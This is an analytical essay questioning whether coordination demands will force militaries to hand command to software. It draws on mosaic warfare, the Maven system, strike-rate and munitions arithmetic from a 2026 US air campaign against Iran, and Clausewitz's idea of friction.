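# Will coordination demands force militaries to automate command? The skeptical case

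## The overload argument and what its critics deny

Command and control is the military term for running a force. The official American definition, which the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* quotes, treats the pair as one activity: "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". But the two can be separated. Command is deciding what a force should achieve and answering for it, while control is directing and adjusting the units that carry out the decision. For example, a general commands by deciding to take a bridge by Thursday, and will lose the job if the attack is a disaster. Staff officers control the attack by working out which battalion crosses first and rerouting the second when the road floods.

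Since the late 2010s, some American strategists have argued that coordinating military forces will soon exceed what human commanders and staffs can do, because they expect future forces to consist of many small, dispersed units, a lot of them uncrewed. According to this overload argument, militaries will then have to give the job to software or lose to rivals that do. In its boldest versions, militaries hand over command itself, so that software chooses aims, priorities or attacks without a human deciding each one. Automating command in that sense is a much bigger step than using software to route, schedule or advise, and much of the dispute is about whether the argument supports it.

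### Mosaic warfare

The most developed form of the argument grew out of mosaic warfare, a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency for high-risk technology. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017) presented it as a way to turn complexity into a weapon, using cheap sensors, command posts and crewed and uncrewed systems that commanders could recombine quickly. The name compares these parts to the tiles of a mosaic. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) described future commanders picking weapon systems from a list and fitting them together into a battle plan.

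The main statement came two years later from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm 2020) argued that the United States depends on too few platforms, each too expensive to lose and each built to do everything. It suggested replacing a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several uncrewed vessels, and a section of strike fighters with a single fighter directing a group of missiles and drones. Most of the existing force would stay. DARPA sponsored the study, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office behind the concept, though neither fact is a reason to dismiss the reasoning.

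The kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, most clearly shows the point of breaking up platforms. A destroyer carries the whole chain aboard, with its own radar, combat centre and missiles. Clark and colleagues describe three stages in moving away from that arrangement. First, one platform passes target data to another along a fixed route. Next, a "kill web" gives planners many possible routes before an operation starts. Finally, in mosaic warfare, the routes change during the operation, and a drone used as a sensor might become a decoy or a radio relay the same morning. An enemy that had spent a decade preparing to hit aircraft carriers would instead face strikes from submarines and robot boats.

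Orchestration here means assigning and reassigning many units to tasks from one shared picture of the situation, whether by a staff or by software. The overload argument is fundamentally a claim about orchestration.

### The argument step by step

1. To survive long-range sensors and precision weapons, forces will split into many small units.
2. The number of ways to combine those units grows much faster than the number of units.
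3. Human staffs fall behind. They cannot review the options in time, or they fall back on habits that an enemy can predict.
4. The side that automates the work acts sooner, and with more options.
5. The other side must follow or lose.

Step 2 is arithmetic. If each unit can go to any one of five tasks, ten units can be assigned in 5¹⁰ ways, a little under ten million. Doubling the number of units to twenty squares the number of possible assignments, to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

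A commander faces far fewer decisions than this count suggests. Most of the arrangements are absurd, such as sending a refuelling tanker to hunt submarines, and no staff has ever planned by listing them all. Software cannot list them all either. Sixty units and five tasks give roughly 10⁴² arrangements, so the control system that Clark and colleagues hope could "exhaustively assess combinations" could do so only for small forces, or by discarding nearly everything at the start. Step 2 does establish that good plans may exist which a staff will miss, but counting combinations cannot show whether the plan the staff does find is good enough to win.

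The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3, which has been worded more strongly in some places than in others. The 2020 report says that if the force changed and the planning process did not, commanders and staffs "would have difficulty managing" the larger number of units. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper for a December 2021 symposium, the report's lead author, Clark, called planning by staff and doctrine "too slow" and said it lacked the capacity to combine large numbers of separate units on changing missions. Only incapacity, not difficulty, would force militaries to automate command. The evidence for either was thin. Before turning to their wargames, Clark and colleagues described the benefits of the whole approach as "largely theoretical".

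Steps 4 and 5 bring in the rival. The 2020 report ends its summary with a warning that the United States could become the victim of disruption if it used AI only to improve its present methods. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, made a much stronger claim than Clark's. They called AI-enabled decision-making "inevitable" and wanted it to shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, where generals plan campaigns and wars. They argued that a commander who rejects machine advice because it is incomprehensible risks defeat by an enemy who accepts it. Their support also differs from Clark's. They mention robotic systems and the speed of modern operations, but much of their case is that AI will be the better strategist, and their examples are Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II. That argument also assumes that skill in a game with fixed rules carries over to war.

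### Human command, machine control

Clark, Patt and Schramm propose something milder than the conclusion other people draw from their work. They call for "human command" with "machine control". In outline, a commander works out an approach to the operation, then enters the tasks at a computer along with an estimate of the enemy's strength. The control system finds the units that are in communication, and the commander picks which of them to make available. The system queries each unit for its location, capabilities and condition, and the units in effect bid for the work. Clark, Patt and Schramm compare this to Uber. The software then simulates combinations and proposes one or more courses of action, which are plans that name the units, tactics and movements. The commander and staff review the proposals and choose one, or change the tasks and run the system again.

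Clark and colleagues keep a person in the loop and accept that human review "places a natural upper limit" on the number of tasks and on the commander's span of control, the number of subordinates one commander directs. They also concede that going back and forth with the software would reduce the speed gain it was meant to provide. Their choice of this design suggests that they think control is overloaded, but not command itself. They contrast it with a system that determines what tasks need doing, generates its own orders and approves the plan. Such a system would automate command, and they leave it outside the proposal.

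However, the line between the two could move. The report predicts that commanders will scrutinise the software's recommendations closely at first and accept them more readily as it builds up a record. It also predicts that human staffs will initially send out the orders and that the control system will later take over. A military could drift into automated command this way without anyone choosing it, with commanders still formally in charge but approving every plan within seconds.

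### Four things a military can automate

"AI in command and control" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides of the dispute slide between them.

| What the military automates | Example | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Ranking aircraft by time to target, distance and fuel | Choosing the target, the aircraft and whether to strike |
| The control of units | Matching drones, ships and missiles to tasks, and matching them again after losses | Setting the tasks and limits, approving the plan |
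| A single engagement | A ship's defensive gun that tracks an incoming missile and fires on it | Deciding when to switch the gun on, and under what rules |
| A command decision | Software that picks the tasks, writes the orders and approves the plan | Watching, perhaps |

The rows of the table are not successive steps toward a machine general. A ship's defensive gun has seconds to act, and everyone aboard knows the goal is to avoid being sunk. A navy can automate that engagement completely without coming any closer to letting software decide whether the ship should enter the strait. The opposite failure is also possible, with software setting a campaign's priorities while humans pull every trigger. Clark pointed to air combat and missile defence as the fields where the technology for machine control was already emerging, and seconds count in both. Success there is decent evidence about other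 fast, narrow tasks, but very little evidence about the table's bottom row.

The overload argument, as Clark, Patt and Schramm state it, supports automating the control of units. Extending it to command decisions requires either Hill and Blair's premise that machine strategy is superior or evidence that requiring human approval will become the reason militaries lose wars.

### Military AI in late 2026

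The best-known existing system is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite images and drone video with a yellow box. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. In the table's terms, this is mostly calculation, with some control of units.

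Use of Maven has spread fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported a Pentagon official's count of over 100,000 users in September 2026, double the January figure. It also reported a claim by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

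Maven's record complicates both sides' arguments. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell of more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time just getting the data together. So Clark was right that staffs were overloaded. But Maven relieved them by automating data gathering and calculation, and a person still ordered the strike. These results come from exercises rather than war, and matching the larger cell's output doesn't establish that the smaller one matched its judgment about what to hit. Still, if software can cut the staff needed for a job a hundredfold, human capacity to coordinate is not a fixed limit that a growing force must eventually reach.

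A newer project goes further into planning. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The department's January AI strategy, quoted in Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026), gave its scope as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Army leaders' slogan for the same aim, which appears in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, is "human decisions at machine speed". Taken literally, that is impossible,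 because people cannot decide as fast as machines. At a September hearing in Washington, covered in Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), critics argued more or less that approval becomes a formality if options arrive faster than anyone can check them.

Step 1 of the argument is becoming policy. The Pentagon wants its planned Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A human four-star officer would lead the headquarters, which would pull together the military's scattered drone programmes and build cheap uncrewed systems in quantity. The plan means many more units to coordinate, but despite the command's name, nothing in the memo's account of its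 mission hands command to software.

### Four kinds of denial

Critics of the overload argument do not all deny the same thing.

Some critics deny that decisions are the bottleneck. If a force is short of ammunition, fuel or transport, faster orchestration only means that it starts waiting for them sooner. This objection disputes only step 4, and it has support from inside the Pentagon. Harper reported that Stanley, at the same conference where he praised Maven's pace in Iran, said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not good at tying in its supply chains. He was worried about a fight lasting 90, 120 or 180 days.

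Others think that organizations can absorb the load, so they can grant that forces will split up and that the combinations will multiply, and still reject step 3. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, starts from the same premise as the overload argument, that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions combat demands. The Army concludes that subordinates should make more of them. Under mission command, commanders give subordinates a purpose and limits and let them choose how to act. Clark and colleagues anticipated this response and argued that junior commanders, who have no planning staff, will decide badly or use the textbook tactic that the enemy expects. The worry is fair, but they propose software to help junior commanders, which is some way short of automating senior command.

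A third group holds that machines lack something command needs, either judgment or answerability. On judgment, *ADP 6-0* says that war is not "a mechanical process that can be precisely controlled by machines". Even advocates of machine control see a version of this problem. Clark, Patt and Walton warned in *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare* that an enemy could use feints and probes to teach an unsupervised planning algorithm that bad plans work. On answerability, Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that it does not pass to an AI agent along with the order, so the human commander must own every authority and every risk. He insists on this even though he is an enthusiast who runs dozens of AI agents himself and wants the military to organize such agents into units. Better models could weaken the objection about judgment but not the one about answerability.

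Finally, some critics think the claims are inflated. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cautioned that expectations of agents "may be running ahead of reality" and cited Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argues that some tasks need more computation than a language model can perform. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, answered that "the speed is not hype" and that he had watched agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. On raw capability, the evidence favors Pashkov. In 2023, by the measurements that Nichols cites, models had a 50 percent chance of completing a task that took a human expert four minutes. By August 2026, the task length had passed 16 hours. Performance is still uneven. One model solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts, then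 failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had managed. Critics who base their denial on what software cannot do will have to keep revising it. A more durable objection is to what sellers and sponsors say the speed will achieve on a battlefield.

A critic can hold any one of these denials without the rest. A logistics officer might believe that software would command brilliantly but make little difference while ammunition was short. A military lawyer might accept every claim about speed and still object that a program cannot be held responsible under military law. Proving one denial can also make another less important. If supply sets the pace of a campaign, it hardly matters how well a hierarchy spreads the work of deciding.

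## What sets the pace of a campaign: supply, movement and munitions

Critics who deny that decision-making is the bottleneck mean that some other step is slower and limits the output of the whole process. This claim is hard to check without some arithmetic, partly because advocates and doubters of automation often measure different things. Advocates talk about how long a strike takes, while doubters talk about how many strikes a force can carry out in a day.

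### One strike

Take a single strike, from finding the target to assessing the damage. Let p be the share of that cycle that goes on deciding, and k the factor by which software speeds up the deciding. The whole cycle then gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The first term in the denominator is the part of the cycle that the software doesn't change, and the second is the decision time that remains. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only one part of it.

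In an invented example, a strike takes ten hours. Staff spend one hour deciding, and the other nine go on arming an aircraft, flying it to the target and waiting for pictures of the damage, so p is 0.1. Software that decides ten times as fast cuts the hour to six minutes and the whole strike to nine hours and six minutes, a 1.10-fold speedup. Instant decisions would raise the speedup to 1.11, the most that faster deciding can achieve.

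The formula can support either side, though. If deciding fills nine of the ten hours, the same tenfold speedup in deciding makes the whole cycle more than five times as fast. The gains that advocates quote are usually values of k. An article in Small Wars Journal, for example, credits Maven with speeding up targeting fivefold and Anthropic's language model Claude with another tenfold, which together would make k about 50. With that k, the whole cycle would be 1.11 times as fast if p is 0.1 and 8.5 times as fast if p is 0.9. A value of k alone is therefore a poor guide to the overall gain, and the real disagreement is about p.

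In practice p depends on the weapon. A Tomahawk cruise missile fired from 1,000 miles away, roughly the limit of its range, spends nearly two hours in the air however quickly someone approved the launch. When an armed drone is already circling above a truck, its missile needs only seconds, and nearly all the delay comes from people deciding whether to fire. In 2000 John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes". Militaries passed that mark long ago, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, but they can only do so where a weapon is already within reach.

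Skeptics should also be careful about which delays they assume software can't shorten. Stanley told a conference covered by Defense One that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Some of the nine "other" hours in a real strike were spent waiting for information, and software has shortened that wait.

### A whole campaign

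A force at war has hundreds of strikes under way at once, so the length of any one cycle matters less than the number it completes. For a campaign, a better approximation is

strikes per day = the smallest of T, S and M

where T is the number of targets that staffs can find, check and approve in a day, S is the number that aircraft, ships and launchers can reach, and M is the number for which they have munitions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that T is 1,000, S is 400 and M is 600. The force hits 400 targets a day. If software raises T to 10,000, the force still hits 400 targets a day.

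M depends on how long the war lasts. A force that starts with a stock of I missiles and receives r new ones each day can fire, on average, I/D + r a day over a war of D days. The United States began 2026 with around 3,000 Tomahawks and was building fewer than 200 a year, or about one every two days. It could therefore fire 100 a day in a war of 30 days, but only 17 a day in a war of 180 days. New production adds almost nothing in either case. Targeting can look like the bottleneck for the first month, while the force still has a stock to draw on, but missiles can become the limit if the war continues. This makes Stanley's worry about a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days more serious than it sounds.

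The minimum is a crude model. It treats all munitions as equally good, when planners routinely substitute cheap bombs for expensive missiles. It also counts strikes rather than their effects, so it misses any gain from software that picks better targets for the same bombs. But it does provide a way to test whether decision-making was the bottleneck. If it was, faster decisions should lead to more strikes, and the force should not run short of something else first.

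### The air campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign that began on February 28, 2026, is the best test so far. US forces used Maven throughout, and the totals are public.

The campaign opened very fast. US Central Command carried out 900 strikes in 12 hours, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, which calls that pace impossible under traditional human planning. *The Machine Decides* (2026), a post on the blog The Kade Frequency, puts the first 24 hours at over 1,000 targets. Airforce Technology gives more than 3,000 targets for the first week and about 6,000 by March 12. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, including 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defense targets.

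Simple division turns these totals into rates.

| Period | Targets struck (approx.) | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–7 | 2,000 | 330 |
| Days 8–13 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Days 14–38 | 7,000 | 280 |
| Whole campaign | 13,000 | 340 |

The busiest day was the first, when planners had presumably been preparing the target list for weeks and every ship and aircraft started with full magazines. The rate never got near 1,000 again. Meanwhile, classified usage of Maven rose 89 percent month to month during the campaign, and peak daily usage, measured in the chunks of text that language models process, rose more than fortyfold, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

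The strike rate fell, whereas one would expect it to rise as staffs got used to the system if approval had been the bottleneck and software was removing it. This is only weak evidence for the skeptics, since worthwhile targets in Iran were also running out and commanders may have chosen to slow down. Still, there is little sign in these numbers that human approval held the campaign back.

According to Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims to use AI to let the United States hit 1,000 targets an hour. The 38-day Iran campaign averaged 14 an hour. At 1,000 an hour, US forces would have finished the campaign in 13 hours and, using one Tomahawk per target, would have run through a stock of 3,000 in three hours.

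The goal is somewhat unclear. Arquilla writes of targets hit, while Vision of Humanity describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, set after exercises with Maven. A staff could sensibly make 1,000 decisions an hour if most of them were to dismiss a false alarm or move a drone, but 1,000 hits an hour would need a fleet and an arsenal that the United States does not have. Anyone who treats the decision rate as a strike rate assumes that supply, movement and munitions will keep up.

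Arquilla, a long-time defense analyst and a critic of the campaign, also divides the day by the number of targets. At 500 targets a day, he calculates, each got just under three minutes of consideration, and at 1,000 an hour each would get less than four seconds. This mixes up the two formulas. Three minutes is the interval between one target and the next, and it would be the time spent on each only if a single person handled all of them in turn. Fifty teams working side by side could give every target well over two hours at the same daily rate. The number of teams is what we would need to know, and the totals do not reveal it. (Hurry may well have cost lives all the same, and the strike on a school in Minab on the first day is the case that critics cite.)

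The software probably helped the United States reach the 13,000 targets. Klare describes commanders using Maven to sort possible targets by type, rank them, read the damage reports after an attack and produce a new list, all within minutes. A staff working with separate systems would have been slower or needed many more people. But militaries reached high strike rates before the software existed. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq carried out more than 40,000 air strikes in 43 days, close to 1,000 a day, with planning methods that are now outdated. The comparison is rough because a "strike" in the 1991 records is not the same unit as a "target" in the White House count. Still, the coalition had a huge number of aircraft close to the enemy (a large S), which the United States lacked in 2026.

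### What ran short

The long-range missiles and the interceptors ran low first. Tomahawks are the clearest example of why. *Last Rounds?*, an April assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that more than 1,000 were fired in 39 days, which CSIS thought could have been nearly every Tomahawk available in the region. Factories had recently been making fewer than 200 a year, so the Navy was firing them almost fifty times as fast as industry replaced them. Ships also cannot yet reload Tomahawks at sea, so a destroyer that has emptied its launchers has to sail back to a port.

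For missile defense, the United States relied on Patriot and on THAAD, a longer-range system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitude.

| Munition | Fired in the war | Left by summer 2026 | Made per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | over 1,500 | 759–827 | about 600, half of them for allies |
| THAAD interceptor | about 170–220 | 234–278 | 96 |
| Tomahawk | over 1,000 | about 2,000 | under 200 |

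The numbers fired and the yearly output come mostly from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), and the counts of remaining interceptors come from CSIS estimates that Stars and Stripes (2026) published in July. Inventories are classified, so analysts estimate them from budget documents and reported use, and the figures have changed as the fighting resumed. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) reported that by November CSIS thought two-thirds of the prewar Patriots and around half of the THAAD interceptors were gone.

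Money does not rebuild missile stocks quickly. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Tomahawk stocks will return to their prewar level in late 2030 and THAAD stocks at the end of 2029. The Navy has asked for 785 Tomahawks in the 2027 budget, and the first of them should arrive in March 2030. JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, is an exception. US forces also fired over 1,100 of these, but the Air Force had bought nearly 500 a year for a decade, so deliveries already on order will refill the stock within about a year.

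Budget decisions made years before this campaign limited its supply of missiles. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* traces them to the 1990s, when the Pentagon planned for short regional wars and told its suppliers to merge, and the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to 5. Ever since, the services have preferred to buy aircraft and ships, which are visible and last 30 years, over missiles that sit in a bunker. Giving a targeting staff its answer in four seconds instead of four minutes would not make up for missile contracts that were not signed in 2021.

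### Did the shortage change anything?

In July 2026, President Trump reportedly called off plans for a major attack on Iran because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, citing the New York Times. On July 20 an unnamed US official had told the Washington Post that "we do not have enough [munitions] to safely sustain operations", as quoted in a munitions report by JINSA (2026), a pro-Israel defense think tank. If the account is right, a shortage of defensive weapons limited an offensive. The United States had plenty of bombs to drop on Iran but was less sure it could shoot down what Iran would fire back at American bases and Gulf cities.

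The administration has at various times denied any shortage of critical munitions, blamed President Biden for giving too many weapons to Ukraine, and argued that manufacturers will soon produce more. The last two responses suggest that there is a shortage. CSIS found that only four of the 102 items on the Pentagon's list of aid to Ukraine were also used in the air war against Iran. The only significant one was Patriot, and some of the roughly 600 interceptors sent were newly built or supplied by European countries.

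The Pentagon's inspector general then contradicted the denials in a September report to Congress. The report put the cost of the war up to June 30 at $33.4 billion, including $22.3 billion for munitions. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) quotes the report's finding that the spending "has resulted in strategic inventory shortfalls and revealed industrial base bottlenecks".

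Mortars, artillery shells and ordinary bombs stayed plentiful, however. CSIS concluded in April that there were enough missiles to go on fighting Iran "under any plausible scenario". By August an official was calling some stocks "extremely low", but ABC News's *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) cited analysts who said the country could still escalate to full-scale war if it wanted. It could do so because bombs could be substituted for missiles. Once US forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defense, aircraft could fly close enough to use bombs with a JDAM guidance kit, which cost less than $100,000 each. A JASSM delivers the same 1,000-pound payload for $2.6 million. Even if every Tomahawk and JASSM hit a separate target, they would account for only about one in six of the 13,000 targets.

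So the Iran war supports a narrower version of the bottleneck argument than some skeptics would like. A lack of munitions limited which weapons commanders could use, probably which attacks the president was willing to order, and above all what the United States could do next, but it did not cap the number of targets hit in those 38 days. In a war with China, the skies might never become safe enough for aircraft to use the cheap bombs they dropped on Iran. M would then consist largely of long-range missiles that take years to replace, a prospect that worries even the CSIS analysts who are calm about Iran.

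### Movement on the ground

In a land war the force itself has to advance, a constraint that air campaigns mostly avoid. Robert Helmbold, an analyst for the US Army, compiled historical data on rates of advance around 1990. The rates vary enormously between operations, but armies that meet resistance usually gain a few kilometers a day, and Helmbold's data suggest that forces in combat operations stand still most of the time. A tank can cover five kilometers in about five minutes, so a faster tank would not speed up an army that advances five kilometers a day.

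Armies spend some of their time at a halt waiting for orders, and automated command could shorten that wait. They also stop to bring up fuel and shells, clear mines and sleep. Rates of advance alone don't show how much time each of these takes. In the famous cases where historians do know why an army stopped, the cause tends to be supply. Patton's tanks stopped in eastern France at the end of August 1944 because they were out of gasoline, not because he had trouble deciding what to do next.

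The war in Ukraine is a harder case for everybody. A shortage of shells clearly limited Ukraine's operations early in 2024, when its defense minister wrote to European colleagues that its guns could fire only about 2,000 a day against a minimum need of 6,000. Supply later improved, and a purchasing scheme run by the Czech government aimed to deliver 1.8 million large-caliber shells in 2025, or nearly 5,000 a day. The US Army fell well short of its own production goal of 100,000 shells a month, Breaking Defense (2026) reported in July, citing a Pentagon watchdog. A $500 million plant in Texas that opened in 2024 had not made a single usable component (Altman, 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). The United States can have plenty of shells for bombing Iran, where it needed hardly any, and still have far too few for a war fought like Ukraine's.

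Yet shell supply evidently isn't the only thing that sets the pace, because Russia has generally had more shells and has still advanced slowly. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced between 15 and 70 meters a day. That is slower than the British advance at the Somme in 1916, as Arquilla also points out.

The campaign in Ukraine is slow partly because drones now watch the front constantly and can hit a vehicle soon after it appears. Arquilla credits Ukraine's growing use of AI-guided drones with helping to stop much larger Russian forces. If he is right, much faster finding and striking has helped to slow the campaign as a whole. When both sides can strike quickly, movement is dangerous, and an army that cannot move cannot exploit its staff's decisions. This complicates the overload argument, which tends to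 rest on the assumption that faster decisions produce a faster war. It also complicates the pure supply argument, because targeting technology did change what happened on the battlefield.

### Where deciding is the slow step

In missile defense, the skeptics' arithmetic turns against them, and flight times explain why. For a ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time its engine burns, the flight lasts

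t = √(2R/g)

where R is the range and g is the acceleration of gravity. A missile fired from 300 kilometers away arrives in about four minutes, and one fired from 1,000 kilometers away in about seven and a half. The defender does not get all of that. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile comes from 500 kilometers away and takes five minutes and 20 seconds, that radar needs the first minute to detect and track it, and that the interceptor has to leave 90 seconds before impact. That leaves two minutes and 50 seconds to decide what the object is, where it will land and which battery should fire.

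Ships can have less time. Because the Earth curves, a radar 20 meters above the water first detects a missile flying five meters above the waves at a distance of about 28 kilometers. The missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds at just under the speed of sound, or in 30 seconds at three times that speed. A soldier who hears a small attack drone 300 meters away, approaching at 100 kilometers an hour, has 11 seconds to react.

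In air and missile defense, p is large because radars and interceptors already work in seconds and people do not. The speed-up formula also leaves out the deadline. Saving an hour on a ten-hour bombing mission makes it 10 percent shorter, but saving 20 seconds against an incoming missile can determine whether it is intercepted at all. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war, by CSIS's count, and an operator who could comfortably handle any one of them may be unable to handle 15 that arrive together. If the overload argument were only about air and missile defense, the skeptics ought to concede it.

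A long-range attack drone flying 500 kilometers at 180 kilometers an hour takes nearly three hours to arrive, so no single drone puts much time pressure on defenders. The difficulty is choosing which drones to shoot down from a helicopter with a gun and which to hit with a million-dollar air-to-air missile, while saving the Patriots for the ballistic missiles that nothing else in the region can stop. Software is good at matching scarce weapons to many targets, and doing this well makes the stock last longer.

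Even so, the decision is the bottleneck only within a single attack. Over a campaign, the bottleneck in missile defense was the supply of interceptors. Park warned in July, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, that low stocks might force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. Presumably, that could mean firing one interceptor at a missile when they would prefer to fire two. A system that fires faster doesn't relieve the shortage, and it makes the shortage worse if it fires at false alarms.

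The case for speed is stronger in hunting missile launchers. A truck that fires a missile and drives off can be hit for only a few minutes, so the side that finds and approves targets sooner destroys more of them. Each launcher destroyed also saves several interceptors. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said that AI let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Iranian ballistic missile launches fell by 90 percent after the first week, and CSIS says that is why the interceptors held out. It is unclear whether AI caused the fall, because heavy bombing of known bases or an Iranian decision to save missiles would have produced the same curve. Still, faster targeting could raise M by destroying more launchers, an effect that the simple minimum misses because it treats T and M as independent.

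In Ukraine, human attention has become the scarce input. Arquilla writes that the country builds thousands more drones than it has trained operators, so one person often guides several drones toward the battle area and picks out targets, and software flies the final attack. Automating this last stage eases the shortage of operators, but it happens well below the level of command that sets the army's goals.

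This could spread. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* describes the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which is meant to field some 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. That is about 450 a day, more than the number of targets US forces hit per day in Iran. Most will have far too little range for such a war, since a typical small attack drone reaches about 20 miles. But if cheap weapons with longer range follow, M could rise until T is the smallest number, and an objection based on today's missile stocks would no longer hold. LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, already flies about 500 miles and costs $35,000, but the United States did not have enough of them in the Iran war to match Iran's salvos.

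Until then, software may speed up a campaign more by helping with supply than by helping with targeting. Arquilla, a harsh critic of AI-assisted bombing, thinks AI handles aerial refueling, the stocking of forward bases and the prediction of repairs extremely well. The Pentagon seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Stanley said in September that the war had revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, and his department is now adding supply-chain and readiness data to Maven.

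## Friction and judgment: why a faster decision may be worth little

The arithmetic of supply and movement assumes that every decision is a good one. A well-supplied force with air support can still harm itself if it strikes the wrong building or sends orders to a battalion that took a wrong turn in the night. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, gave the classic account of why such errors are so common, and many skeptics of automated command start from it.

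### Clausewitz's account

Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," and he called this difficulty friction. His example is a traveler who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey easily, with fresh horses on a good road. But the next station has no decent horses, the country turns hilly, the road gets worse and night falls, and in the end he is glad to reach a miserable inn. An army faces the same kind of ordinary setbacks, and it consists of thousands of people, any of whom can delay the rest.

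Clausewitz was using the word "friction" by September 1806, in a letter to his future wife written less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt (Watts 2004, *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*). In Book I of *On War*, which his widow published after his death, he gives danger, physical exertion and information a chapter each before the chapter on friction itself. Chance and the enemy's reactions run through the whole book. Separating these sources of friction shows which of them would not affect a machine.

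| Source of friction | Example | Does software suffer from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A gunner under shellfire sets the wrong range | No, though the people around it do |
| Exertion | An officer awake for 30 hours misreads a map reference | No |
| Poor information | Two scouts report one column and the staff counts two | Yes |
| Chance | Fog hides a crossing for three hours | Yes |
| An opponent who reacts | The enemy leaves a dummy battery behind and moves the real one | Yes |

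Software is not subject to fear or exhaustion, two of the five sources of friction. This is a real advantage, since both have ruined many plans, but skeptics tend to pass over it quickly.

Friction differs from ordinary bad luck because war involves an opponent. Clausewitz defined war as "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale". Unlike a storm, an enemy can study a fleet before attacking it. An enemy who works out which reports a headquarters trusts can send it false ones, and can deceive a program in the same way.

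### Does technology remove friction or move it?

After the Gulf War of 1991, some American officers and analysts expected sensors and computers to eliminate most friction. One Washington policy center predicted information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy". Watts, a retired Air Force officer who had worked on the official survey of the war's air campaign, wrote his study to test these expectations and concluded that they were wrong. His most striking evidence was his finding that the coalition's frictions were "not appreciably different in scope or magnitude" from those the Germans met while conquering France in May 1940, even though the coalition had satellites, stealth aircraft and guided bombs.

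Friction has no unit of measurement, so the comparison is a historian's judgment. Watts knew this was a weakness. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank for long-range assessment, had asked in late 1995 whether friction had been declining in recent decades. Watts eventually proposed two candidate measures, the time a side takes to complete a decision cycle and the number of workable options it has left. One can improve while the other worsens. A staff can shorten its decision cycle by skipping checks without reducing the friction it faces.

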